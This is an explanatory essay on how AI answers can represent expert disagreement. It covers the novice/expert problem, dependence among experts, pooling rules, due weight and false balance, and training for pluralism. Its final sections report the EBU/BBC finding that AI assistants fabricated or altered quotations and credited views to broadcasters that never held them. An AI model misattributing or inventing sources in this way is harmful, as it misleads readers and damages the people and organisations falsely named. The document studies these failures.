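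When experts reach different conclusions from the same data, the cause is probably their **method**. For example, part of the dispute among minimum-wage economists is over whether to count jobs or jobs per resident. An answer should name the choice and show how it changes the result, as in the example of the state with 1,000 people. It can then give the reasons for each choice without implying that the studies disagree on the raw numbers.

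A **forecast** has an outcome and a deadline, so the test is to ask each side what would prove it wrong, and by when. Michael and colleagues asked researchers about an "NLP winter", in which funding and jobs would fall by at least half from their peak. They found that 30 per cent expected one within ten years and 62 per cent within thirty. Summarising this as "Researchers are divided over whether a crash is coming" would lose most of that information. An answer should give the event, the date and, where it can, each side's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that any difference in confidence can count as a disagreement, though it calls this use of the word slightly artificial. It is useful for forecasts, because two people who put the chance of a crash at 55 per cent and 95 per cent both expect one but would prepare for it differently.

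Finally, two economists could agree that a minimum wage rise would eliminate 2 per cent of low-paid jobs and increase the pay of everyone who kept theirs, and still disagree about whether to introduce it. A dispute that would remain even if both sides agreed on all the facts, including what will happen, is about **values**. An answer should report the shared facts as the experts' finding, then say what each side gives weight to. Economists' greater knowledge of what a minimum wage does gives them no special authority over how much a lost job matters.

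### Goldman's novice and the two experts

However well an answer sorts out the dispute, a reader with no training in the subject may still face two experts who disagree. Goldman asks whether such a reader can ever be justified in trusting one over the other, and lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the two experts' arguments, their track records, their interests and biases, other experts' appraisals of them, and the number of other experts on each side.

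Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which a novice cannot check. But a novice can still see whether each expert answers the other's objections. If one always does and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman says quick, polished replies are a much weaker sign, because good debaters and coached witnesses can produce them too. A chatbot's summary can easily leave out which objections went unanswered, while its fluent prose makes both sides sound equally polished. Including the replies, and saying where a side has none, restores some of the lost evidence.

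Appraisals include degrees and professional accreditation. They show that established members of a field think someone has mastered its accepted methods. This helps little when the two experts have similar credentials or the whole field shares a bias.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. An answer that names two researchers should therefore mention who paid for their work if the funding differs. Interests won't always distinguish one expert from another. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a novice should do when all the experts may have interests at stake, or when nobody knows which ones do, and suggests that this is often our situation.

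Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Novices can use them even if they couldn't have judged the experts' answers at the time, because some questions become easy to answer later. In 2001 only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check by looking up. This works for weather forecasters and some economic predictions, but works badly for disputes that time does not settle, including most of philosophy.

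*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and argues for giving up Goldman's problem altogether. It describes two broad ways to decide whom to believe, assessing the issue or assessing the experts, and says Goldman and his successors chose to assess the experts because assessing the issue is so unpromising for a novice. If assessing the experts fails too, an answer can still tell readers accurately how the field divides, but it should not encourage them to choose which expert to believe from two short profiles.

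### When the numbers count

Chatbots most often offer the remaining kind of evidence, the number of experts on each side, in phrases like "most economists". Goldman argues that this number can be much weaker evidence than it seems. A rumour does not become more credible when more people repeat it. Similarly, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so hearing from a hundred of them is no better than hearing from the guru.

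The point can be made exact. Take a question with two possible answers and even prior odds, and suppose that each expert is right 70 per cent of the time, whichever answer is true. By Bayes' rule, an expert's opinion multiplies the odds by

P(expert says H | H is true) / P(expert says H | H is false) = 0.7 / 0.3 = 7/3.

One expert in favour of H moves the odds from 1:1 to 7:3, a probability of 70 per cent. Five experts who independently favour H move the odds to (7/3)⁵, or about 69:1, a probability of 98.6 per cent.

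Now suppose that four of the five experts always repeat the fifth. Once the fifth has spoken, each of the others is certain to say the same thing whether the claim is true or false, so each multiplies the odds by 1/1 and the probability stays at 70 per cent. It also stays there if each has only an 80 per cent chance of repeating the fifth in either case, because the ratio is 0.8/0.8, which is still 1.

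For a second expert, Y, to add anything to a first, X, Goldman requires that

P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, H is false).

So the number of experts who agree can count as evidence even when they aren't fully independent. Y's agreement still adds something if Y listens to X, as long as Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. The table shows the same calculation for two cases in between. In one, each of the other four copies the first expert half the time and otherwise judges alone. In the other, each checks the first expert's work, always accepts a correct answer and has an even chance of catching and correcting a wrong one.

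| How the other four experts reach their view | Each multiplies the odds by | Probability that all five are right |
|---|---|---|
| Judge independently | 2.33 | 98.6% |
| Check the first expert's work | 2.00 | 97.4% |
| Copy half the time | 1.31 | 87.2% |
| Always copy | 1.00 | 70.0% |

A larger camp can therefore carry less weight than a smaller one. If five experts who all follow one leader disagree with two who worked independently, and the leader and both independents are each right 70 per cent of the time, the view the two share has a 70 per cent chance of being right.

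### Lackey's objection and the replies

David Coady criticizes Goldman's reasoning in *When experts disagree* (2006). He agrees that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions holds in general, and says the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey made the best-known objection in 2013. Christensen and Lackey (2013), in *Introduction*, describe its target as the common assumption that disagreement with several peers counts for more than disagreement with one only if the peers' beliefs are independent. Peers are people roughly equal in their knowledge of the evidence and skill at judging it.

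Lackey first sets aside partial dependence. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt illustrate why with two experts who read the same new book and separately accept its conclusion. Both rely on the book, but each also applied their own expertise to it, so hearing from both is better than hearing from one.

The remaining case is complete dependence. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If he thought about whether Beth was reliable, or looked over the answer, his agreement is some evidence that the answer is right. If he copied blindly, his agreement is no evidence, but he also formed his belief irrationally and so is not Beth's peer. Lackey argues that we can explain either case without a rule that dependent opinions don't count.

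Barnett replies in *Belief Dependence* that this works only if "peer" means someone equally rational. A blind copyist is exactly as accurate as the person copied, so anyone who defines peers by accuracy still needs the rule. Barnett also describes a case in which nobody copies and nobody is irrational. Dawn judges the sex of chickens from their head movements, and millions of other people judge it from their strut. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should put the chances at about even, because the millions were bound to agree with one another.

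Barnett asks whether we could have predicted the second person's opinion with certainty from the first person's opinion and how the second person works. If so, the second opinion adds nothing. This test keeps most of what is attractive in Lackey's objection. If Chad sometimes catches Beth's mistakes, we could not have been sure that he would agree, so his agreement counts. The table supports this, since in it four experts who check a colleague's work are almost as good as four who start from scratch. Goldman also allowed for this, giving the example of someone who hears another expert's reasons, looks for flaws the other had missed, and ends up agreeing. In the cases that matter for an answer, the dispute is narrower than it looks, because agreement between experts who influence each other can still count, unless it was certain whatever the truth.

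Counting the experts who agree can be misleading even when they have not influenced each other. Economists who have never met may all use the same dataset and statistical design, and a flaw in either would mislead them all. In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) distinguishes deciding for oneself from having a different perspective, and argues that both make a mistaken consensus less likely because they bring in more critical viewpoints.

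Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, distinguish three sources of dependence: sharing evidence, conferring, and having similar training. When sources share evidence, people tend to overlook how much of it is repeated. Dependence can also make agreement more informative. Barnett gives the example of two people with complementary skills who almost never make the same mistake, so when they agree they are very probably right, and the probability can exceed the 98.6 per cent figure.

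No one can calculate the equivalent figure for a real profession either. Pilditch and colleagues show that the standard Bayesian tools work for a handful of sources but fail when the sources in a network also talk to one another, for reasons more basic than a lack of computing power. An answer that cites a letter signed by 500 economists can still report how many signatories have studied the question themselves, and whether the research behind the letter draws on more than one dataset.

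## Choosing between one answer, a pooled estimate and a range of views

Once it is clear what experts disagree about, an answer can state one view, give a single probability pooled from several experts, report how many experts take each position, or set out a range of views with the reasons for them. The right choice depends on how divided the experts are and on how the reader will use the answer.

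Two votes by the Chicago panel of economists show why the size of the split matters. The psychologist Koehler used both in an experiment, leaving out panel members who gave no opinion (*Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, 2016). In one vote, 93 per cent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, 5 per cent were uncertain and 2 per cent disagreed. In the other, 38 per cent agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 27 per cent were uncertain and 36 per cent disagreed.

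A chatbot can give a single answer to the carbon question if it adds that nearly all of the panel agreed. A single answer on the minimum wage would suggest a false consensus, because even the largest group of experts is well short of half.

A pooled probability suits a forecast that someone has to act on, such as whether a disease will be gone by 2030 when a budget depends on it. The distribution of opinion suits a reader who wants to know the state of a field, but it requires a poll. A range of views takes longest to read, but it is the only form that shows why experts disagree, so it suits disputes over definitions, methods or values. Pooling is little use for disputes over values because there are no probabilities to average. An answer can combine forms, for example by giving how a panel of experts split and then each side's main reason.

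### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers who train models to represent many views mostly use three definitions from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*.

Overton pluralism means giving the whole range of reasonable answers in one response. It is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Steerable pluralism means the model can answer faithfully from a particular perspective when asked. Distributional pluralism means the model gives each answer as often as members of a chosen population do. The table applies all three to the minimum-wage proposition.

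| Kind of pluralism | What the user does | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Asks whether a higher minimum wage makes it harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | One reply with all the main positions: yes, because employers cut staff when labour costs more; not noticeably, because many employers can absorb the cost; the evidence does not settle it |
| Steerable | Asks the same question, and tells the model to answer as an economist who thinks employers hold wages down | One reply from that position: not noticeably, because these employers can pay more without cutting jobs |
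| Distributional | Asks the same question in 100 separate chats | About 38 replies that say yes, 27 that say it is uncertain and 36 that say no |

Distributional pluralism does little for an individual reader, who asks once, gets one view and can't tell that the next person got the opposite one. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it mainly for simulating populations and trying out surveys. An answer that states the 38, 27 and 36 per cent every time is more useful to a reader.

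Those figures should come from a poll where one exists, because models are unreliable at estimating them. In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) asked four small open models to reproduce how groups of people had split over whether messages were hateful, offensive or abusive. The models did acceptably when told to consider several perspectives, but often failed to capture the full spread when the prompt also included a few worked examples. Larger models may do better, though the ones Gürdal and Torul tested understated the economists' uncertainty on average.

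Steerable pluralism relies on the user to choose a perspective, so the user must already know which schools of thought exist. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that a broadly defined perspective can turn into a stereotype. The request "Answer as a conservative economist" is more likely to produce a stereotype than one that specifies a position on employers' power over wages.

Overton pluralism is the closest to what a reader of a disputed question needs, but its definition of "reasonable" is too broad for expert questions. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Many people reject human-caused warming, so the second test could admit their view even though climate scientists overwhelmingly reject it. For expert questions, the population in that test should be the relevant experts.

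Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a badly drawn window can produce false balance, and suggest stating the support for each answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that an answer should be judged on whether people hold the views it includes, as well as on how many views it covers. It also points out that the list of acceptable views depends on who proposed them and who judged them defensible. Drawing up such a list is therefore an editorial decision, and developers should publish who made it.

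### What pooling does to a disagreement

The two best-known rules for pooling take different kinds of average. In linear pooling, the pooled probability of an event A is

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A),

where P₁ to Pₙ are the experts' probabilities and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. Logarithmic pooling, also called geometric pooling, multiplies instead of adding. It starts from a list of possibilities, exactly one of which will happen, and gives each possibility s the probability

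P(s) = c × P₁(s)^w₁ × P₂(s)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(s)^wₙ,

where c is whatever number makes the results add up to 1.

Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, imagine three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20, 60 and 70 per cent. The linear pool, a weighted average, is 50 per cent with equal weights. If the third epidemiologist works mainly on other diseases and gets a weight of 1/5, while the other two get 2/5 each, the average falls to 46 per cent. The logarithmic pool with equal weights uses the cube root of 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7, which is 0.438, for eradication and the cube root of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3, which is 0.458, for no eradication. Scaling these to add up to 1 gives a 49 per cent chance of eradication.

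| Experts' probabilities | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 60% and 70% | 50% | 49% |
| Ten experts at 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Five experts at 90%, five at 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Nine experts at 50%, one at 1% | 45% | 39% |

In the third row, both rules give a probability of 50 per cent, which no expert on the panel believes. Ten undecided experts would produce the same number, but these ten have all made up their minds. Someone who has to bet tomorrow might reasonably use 50 per cent, but it would mislead a reader who wants to know what experts think. That reader would be surprised when a single new study moved the estimate most of the way to 10 or 90.

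Pooling to a range can still hide how the experts are divided. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a rule that keeps every probability between the lowest and the highest, here 10 to 90 per cent. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended this approach, arguing that no single compromise is uniquely rational, so a group should suspend judgement among all of them. But "10 to 90 per cent" could equally describe experts spread evenly across the range. Writing "five said 90 per cent and five said 10" is hardly longer and shows how they split.

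The fourth row shows how the rules differ. Logarithmic pooling gives much more influence to an expert who is nearly certain. If one expert says 0 per cent, the pooled estimate is zero whatever the other nine say, so the rule only works if no expert gives that answer.

Linear pooling can also make two events look related when every expert thinks they are independent. Suppose two experts each think that whether a drug passes its trial is independent of whether a central bank cuts interest rates. The first gives each event an 80 per cent chance, and so gives both together 64 per cent. The second gives each 20 per cent, and both together 4 per cent. An equally weighted linear pool gives 50 per cent for each event and 34 per cent for both, whereas independence would give 25 per cent for both. The pool therefore implies that a successful drug trial raises the chance of a rate cut from 50 to 68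 per cent, which neither expert thinks. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a theorem that linear pooling avoids this only if one expert has all the weight, or if the experts agree on the probability of at least one of the events.

The 34 per cent figure makes sense if one of the two experts has the right probabilities and nobody knows which. The drug passing its trial would then be evidence for the optimist, who also expects the rate cut, so a pass would make the cut more likely. Readers who see only the two 50 per cent figures may multiply them and get 25 per cent. A system that pools linearly should therefore also pool the experts' probabilities for the combined event and state the result.

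Logarithmic pooling gives 25 per cent in this case. Each of the four combinations of X and Y gets √(0.64 × 0.04) or √(0.16 × 0.16), which both equal 0.16, and scaling makes each 25 per cent. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, propose this kind of result as a formal requirement, which they call factorization preservation. However, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, report that no linear or geometric (logarithmic) rule preserves every judgement of independence unless one expert has all the weight. They also doubt that a rule should preserve independence that is accidental and has no basis in what causes what.

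The result of logarithmic pooling also depends on how finely the possibilities are divided. In another of Elkin and Pettigrew's examples, two forecasters both give a 50 per cent chance of no rain. One gives heavy rain a 1/6 chance and light rain 1/3, and the other reverses them. Pooling just "rain" and "no rain" leaves the chance of no rain at 50 per cent, but pooling all three possibilities raises it to about 51.5 per cent, even though the forecasters agreed on 50.

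Dietrich and List argue that the choice of pooling rule depends on what the pooled estimate is for. They consider linear pooling defensible as a fair summary of what a group thinks. They prefer geometric pooling when the aim is the best estimate and the experts all have the same information, because it gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before pooling or the pooled estimate is updated afterwards.

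Neither average is right if each expert has private evidence. Suppose each member of a climate panel starts from a much lower probability and separately reaches 90 per cent using different data. Together they have more evidence than any one of them, so the pooled figure should be above 90 per cent. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities in this case. With even prior odds, this is the same calculation as the earlier one for five independent experts.

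A chatbot seldom has information about how much evidence the experts share. Koliander and colleagues note that no pooling rule is universally accepted and that different rules can give very different results. An answer with a pooled figure should therefore include the name of the rule, or at least a description such as "the average of ten forecasts", along with the highest and lowest forecasts.

### Weighting experts by their test results

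Experts' predictions can show how much weight each expert deserves. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two equally expert racegoers, Daniel and Fang, who haven't heard the result of yesterday's race. Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar very likely won, and Fang thinks that very unlikely. If Sugar did win, Daniel's opinion about today's race should count for more. In a linear pool, each person's new weight is proportional to their old weight multiplied by the probability they gave to what happened. If Daniel and Fang started with equal weights and gave Sugar a 90 and a 10 per cent chance of having won, their new weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

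One race is a short track record. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a more systematic method, known as the classical model, and set it out in a 1991 book. Each expert answers the questions of interest and also a set of test questions, often ten or more, from the same field. The organisers know the true values for the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a low figure that the true value has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a middle figure that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high figure that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding.

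Cooke scores the test answers for calibration and informativeness. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value fall below the low figure, nine between the low and the middle, nine between the middle and the high, and one above the high. An expert who has eight fall outside the range is badly overconfident. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least that badly by chance. The informativeness score is higher for narrower ranges, since anyone can capture the true value by giving a wide enough range. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off. The method then takes a linear pool of the experts' answers to the real questions.

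Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed the method's record in 2017, using 33 studies carried out between 2006 and 2015. They set the weights on 80 per cent of each study's test questions and checked them on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combined calibration and informativeness. The advantage came from much narrower ranges. The equally weighted pools were better calibrated on average, which matters to a reader who mainly wants to avoid overconfident answers. The review had to use held-out test questions in place of the questions of real interest, because the answers to those often stay unknown for years.

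The method needs experts who will take a test, and test questions that resemble the real ones. These conditions can be met for quantities such as the ash from a volcanic eruption, but not for disputes in moral philosophy. A chatbot cannot run the test when someone asks it a question, but it can report a study that did. When it does, it should say how many experts received any weight, because the figure from a panel of twelve may come almost entirely from two of them.

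Ideally, weights should also vary by subject, so that a climate scientist counts for more on ice and an economist counts for more on taxes. But Dietrich and List show that if an expert's weight changes from event to event within one pool, the pooled figures may no longer behave like probabilities. For example, the chance of "rain or snow" might not equal the chance of rain plus the chance of snow, even on a day when only one of them can happen.

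### Whether the system should add its own judgement

Philosophers have long argued about how to weigh a peer's opposing opinion. Elkin and Pettigrew quote David Christensen's example of five friends who agree to split a restaurant bill evenly with a 20 per cent tip. One does the sum mentally and gets $43 each, and another gets $45. Christensen argues that neither may use the disputed calculation to dismiss the other's answer, and that each should now think the two answers equally likely.

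Adam Elga calls this the **equal weight view**. If two friends were equally likely to be right before they did the sum, each should put their chance of being right at 50 per cent after learning that they disagree. Elga thinks it would be absurd to treat the disagreement as evidence that one is the better judge. On this view, each friend should divide their confidence between $43 and $45, not conclude that the share is $44.

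Thomas Kelly argues that the evidence also matters. In his early work, he held that two peers' opposing opinions cancel out and only the original evidence counts, so whoever reasoned correctly can keep their view. He later adopted the **total evidence view**, on which a peer's disagreement is always part of the evidence but may count for a lot or a little. An example from Jennifer Lackey also counts against automatic compromise. If a colleague, Harry, insists that 2 + 2 is not 4, nobody should become less sure of the sum. A defender of equal weight can reply that Harry has shown he is not a peer. But the main evidence for that is his answer to the disputed sum, which Christensen's rule was supposed to set aside.

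On the equal weight view, a pooled estimate should give every peer the same fixed weight. Kelly's view lets the weights depend on how well the evidence supports each opinion. Whether an AI system should add a judgement of its own also depends on which view is right.

On the equal weight view, a system as reliable as the panel's members counts as one more member. If it agreed with the five experts at 90 per cent in the earlier example, the linear pool would rise from 50 to about 54 per cent. Even that increase may be too large, since the system learned partly from what these experts wrote and may only be repeating some of them. On Kelly's view, a system that has found a mistake in one side's statistics should give that side less weight, however many experts are on it. But then the reader needs to know about the mistake, because it is the evidence for giving that side less weight.

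A system can respect both views by reporting the experts' views first, then giving its own judgement, labelled as such, with the reason. It should not change the weights without saying so, because readers would then mistake the system's opinion for a summary of expert opinion, which is the same problem that unattributed answers have.

### Due weight, and why counts may not be enough

Most AI answers describe experts' views in prose without pooling them, so the weight a view appears to have depends on how much space it gets, where it appears and the wording around it. Under Wikipedia's due weight rule, an article should cover each significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of what the public or editors think. It should be easy to cite standard reference works for a majority view and to name prominent supporters of a significant minority view.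 Articles generally leave out a view held by a tiny minority, unless the article is about that view. When good sources are about equally divided, the article should describe both sides and aim for balance.

An AI system could follow much the same rule. On the carbon tax, it would give the majority's reasons and mention the 2 per cent in a clause, if at all. On the minimum wage, it would give the two camps similar space and also mention the economists who are uncertain, whom two-sided answers usually leave out. Where a good poll exists, the system should give its figures priority over how prominent each view is in publications.

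Koehler tested whether readers can correct for false balance when they have the exact numbers. In the economics experiment, 393 Americans recruited online each saw one of four propositions, with the percentages of the panel that agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The panel had a strong majority on two of the propositions and was divided on the other two. In half the conditions, participants also saw a short comment from one economist on each side and were told that the comments had been chosen that way.

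Participants who saw the paired comments distinguished less sharply between the agreed and the divided propositions. Nearly all of the change was on the agreed propositions, where they perceived less agreement and were less inclined to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. Showing the percentages before or after the comments made no difference to perceived agreement.

The effect was modest, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in perceived agreement. It was not statistically significant on the most numerical measure, which asked how many of 20 further economists would agree. The participants may have understood the percentages well enough but still had an impression of conflict.

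Koehler found a similar pattern in three experiments with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked each film and estimated its overall score. Adding the most positive and most negative excerpts made them slightly worse at separating acclaimed films from mediocre ones. The difference was largest, at 0.59 standard deviations, when they had to rate each excerpt first, which suggests that excerpts do more harm when readers attend to them more closely. Quotations may well be the most vivid part of a chatbot's answer.

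None of these experiments involved chatbots or questions on which people have strong political opinions. Northwestern University (2022) reports three experiments on climate change in which falsely balanced reporting made people doubt the scientific consensus. Stating the consensus in words can help. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* describes experiments in which people gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement that emphasised the broader expert agreement.

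Koehler suggests two other remedies, which his study did not test. One is to present comments in proportion to the number of experts behind them. The other is to point out that someone deliberately chose people who disagree. The first would be easy for an AI system. With a 93 to 2 split, it could quote several economists from the majority and none from the minority, and give the minority's share in a sentence.

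A user's attitude can also change the weight a model gives to a consensus. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether three models would adopt false balance when a user expressed scepticism about science, and none did. Instead, Llama's measured use of language asserting a consensus nearly tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185, while Mistral's answers barely changed. Mistral's behaviour is closer to due weight, since a user's doubts don't alter how many scientists agree.

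### Training a model to give a range of views

Telling a model to include several perspectives often produces thin results. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to give several perspectives without being told to. They started with 218,000 everyday moral and social situations, each with a list of perspectives. They removed near-duplicates and ensured that each situation had a reference list of at least five distinct perspectives.

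The models first learned from 16,000 examples to write a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary. They were then trained with reinforcement learning. For each situation, the model wrote a group of answers, a program scored them, and training made answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

The score had three parts. Coverage, worth up to 1.5 points, was the share of the reference perspectives that the answer included. Uniqueness, worth up to 0.3, was the share of the answer's perspectives that were distinct from one another. Correct format earned up to 0.2. For example, an answer might give six perspectives, one of them a repeat, and cover four of the five on the reference list. Its coverage would be 4/5 and its uniqueness 5/6.

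Fu and colleagues measured coverage by having a second model judge how similar two perspectives were in meaning. They accepted a match only if each perspective was the other's closest counterpart, and then removed both from the pool, so that several vague sentences about fairness could not all count as matches for the same reference. Without this rule, a 3-billion-parameter model's average score on situations with five reference perspectives fell from 54.6 to 39.4.

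The trained models did well on situations held back from training. One with 8 billion parameters scored an average of 47.2 for matching the reference perspectives, compared with 27.3 for the same model when it was only told to give several views. GPT-5.4, a much larger OpenAI model, scored 39.2 with that instruction. Training also clearly improved the small model on a separate benchmark of social and political questions, but these were unlike its training questions, and GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the trained model there (0.441 to 0.428).

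The uniqueness reward prevented padding. When Fu and colleagues removed it, the model's answers kept getting longer, because every extra perspective was another chance to match the reference list. Repetition increased while coverage hardly changed. When they made uniqueness as important as coverage, the average score fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

This method is not yet suitable for expert disputes. The reference lists are a language model's guesses, later checked by people, at what people might say about a moral question. The score does not penalise invented views as long as they differ from the others, so an answer that covered all five reference perspectives and added five that nobody holds would score as well as one that stopped at five. Every reference perspective also counts equally, so on the carbon tax an answer would score as much for the view held by the 2 per cent as for the one held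 by the 93 per cent.

A developer could change all of this without changing the basic method. The reference list could come from the comments that expert panel members write to explain their votes. The score could subtract points for views that nobody on the panel holds, and add points for correctly stating how many experts hold each view.

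## Tracing a view to its holder and reporting it accurately

An answer that presents a range of views helps readers only if it attributes each view to someone who holds it. A system can get this wrong even when it has the right document, for example by attributing an interviewee's opinion to the newspaper that published the interview.

An accurate attribution lets a reader open the document and check whether the claim is there. The reader also learns who is answerable for the claim. Others can press that person for reasons, and he or she may later correct or withdraw it. The reader can also look into the person's past forecasts and funding, two of the kinds of evidence that Goldman thought a novice could use. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) quotes Luis Jiménez of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public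 broadcasters, complaining that AI companies are making "bylines and editorial principles invisible to audiences".

A false attribution also harms whoever it names, because they then have to answer for a view they don't hold. The foreword to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) cites BBC research in which 42 per cent of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of the news contained errors.

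### From a page to the person who holds the view

Tracing starts with a search result and ends with a short record that a writer or a system can turn into a sentence. If the model produced the claim from training instead, the first step is to find a document in which the supposed holder states it. If there is none, the name should be removed from the answer.

The first step is to trace an opinion to the document in which its holder states it, such as a paper, a transcript or a signed post, and a figure to the study that first calculated it. Phrases like "according to" and "a recent study found" show that a claim came from elsewhere. If the original is behind a paywall or no source is listed, the answer should name the last document reached and make clear that it is second-hand, as in "Smith, as quoted in the Financial Times". Wikipedia likewise advises its editors to say where they read something.

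When several pages share an origin, the system should group them, because readers who see four links tend to assume four sources. Pages that copy one another are not independent evidence, and the same is true of experts who do so. The UC Irvine page in the earlier example reprints a newsletter that summarises Neumark and Shirley's review, so a search that finds all three has found one source. Dozens of newspapers may publish the same news agency story under their own names, and a toolkit published with the EBU's study lists wrongly credited syndicated content among the errors AI assistants make. Two pages with the same unusual figure or the same quoted people probably have a common origin.

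The author of a page often doesn't hold the views in it. Reporters pass on what other people think, and economists set out arguments they then reject. It helps to imagine asking the named person, "Is this your view?" Dube and Lindner explain how a wage floor destroys jobs in a competitive labour market, but they would say no if asked whether large job losses are the usual result. An institution holds a view only if it has adopted one, for instance in an official statement.

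Once the holder is known, the system should look for any stake in the matter, such as an employer, a funder or an investment. Two American organisations that publish on the minimum wage share the initials EPI. The Economic Policy Institute, which found that most studies show little or no job loss, gets part of its funding from trade unions. The Employment Policies Institute campaigns against increases, and The New York Times reported in 2014 that it operated from the offices of a public relations firm that also worked for the restaurant industry. An answer that credits a finding to "EPI" doesn't show which side it came from. Neither organisation's funding makes its figures wrong, and a system that excluded every source with a stake would have few left on most policy questions.

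The record should state what the holder claims, how strongly, when, and in what words. The claim should include any limits the holder sets, such as "in restaurants" or "in American data". Strength covers probabilities and words like "may" and "suggests", which summaries often drop. The date should be when the holder made the statement, which can be months before the date on the page. A short quotation lets an editor check the paraphrase later without repeating the search.

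### What journalists at 22 broadcasters found

The largest body of evidence on how often AI assistants fail at this comes from the EBU and the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's material where possible. The broadcasters' journalists then rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and editorializing. They evaluated more than 3,000 responses, according to the EBU, and the main figures come from 2,709 answers to a common set of 30 questions.

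The journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31 per cent of those answers. These included claims that the cited page didn't support, answers with no sources, and incorrect or unverifiable statements about sources. Gemini accounted for much of the total, with serious sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, compared with 24 per cent for ChatGPT and 15 per cent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would be about 18 per cent.

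In 54 per cent of its answers, Gemini used phrases like "according to RTVE and other sources" but linked to another organisation or gave no link. No other assistant did this in more than 4 per cent of answers. The EBU suspects that Gemini was responding only in words to the request for the broadcaster's sources, so people who don't make that request may see this less often.

The broadcasters are also interested parties. They want more control over how AI companies use their work, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. Their journalists marked answers about their own coverage. But the report prints many of the answers with their links, so readers can judge those cases themselves.

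An AI answer can make it hard to trace a claim to its source. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed a claim about Musk's appeal to extremists to a Wikipedia page, without a link. That page credited the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in Le Monde. In the same answer, Gemini relied on a Radio France comedy segment and presented it as reporting. The Finnish broadcaster Yle uses the term "ceremonial citations" for references that look like research but don't support the claims beside them.

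The journalists found serious problems with separating opinion from fact in 6 per cent of answers. That rate is low partly because many of the questions, such as where Elon Musk comes from, called for little opinion. Some of the faulty answers stated a view as fact without saying who held it. Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, but its source was an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra. Others credited a view to the broadcaster that had reported it. Copilot attributed to the German broadcaster ZDF an analysis of climate change and forest fires by Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, which SVT called "deeply troubling" because it had made no such criticism.

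Sometimes the assistant added an opinion and attributed it to the source. ChatGPT credited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF with the judgement that Donald Trump had used "simplistic, even flawed" methods to set tariffs, but RTBF had used neither word.

Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12 per cent had serious problems with them. The rate ranged from 4 per cent for Copilot to 20 per cent for Gemini. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity gave a quotation from a city council spokesperson that the BBC could not find anywhere. It also altered a real quotation from Sharon Graham, the general secretary of the Unite union, changing "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions".

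That change mostly affected the tone, but others changed the meaning. ZDF had quoted the European Parliament as saying that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity wrote that the criteria "remain unmet" and named no speaker. ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's description of a minerals deal to President Zelensky, although the cited page named the right person. A program can catch most of these errors by searching the source for the exact words. If they aren't there, it can remove the quotation marks or the whole quotation. The misattributed Ukrainian quotation would pass that search, so the speaker needs a separate check.

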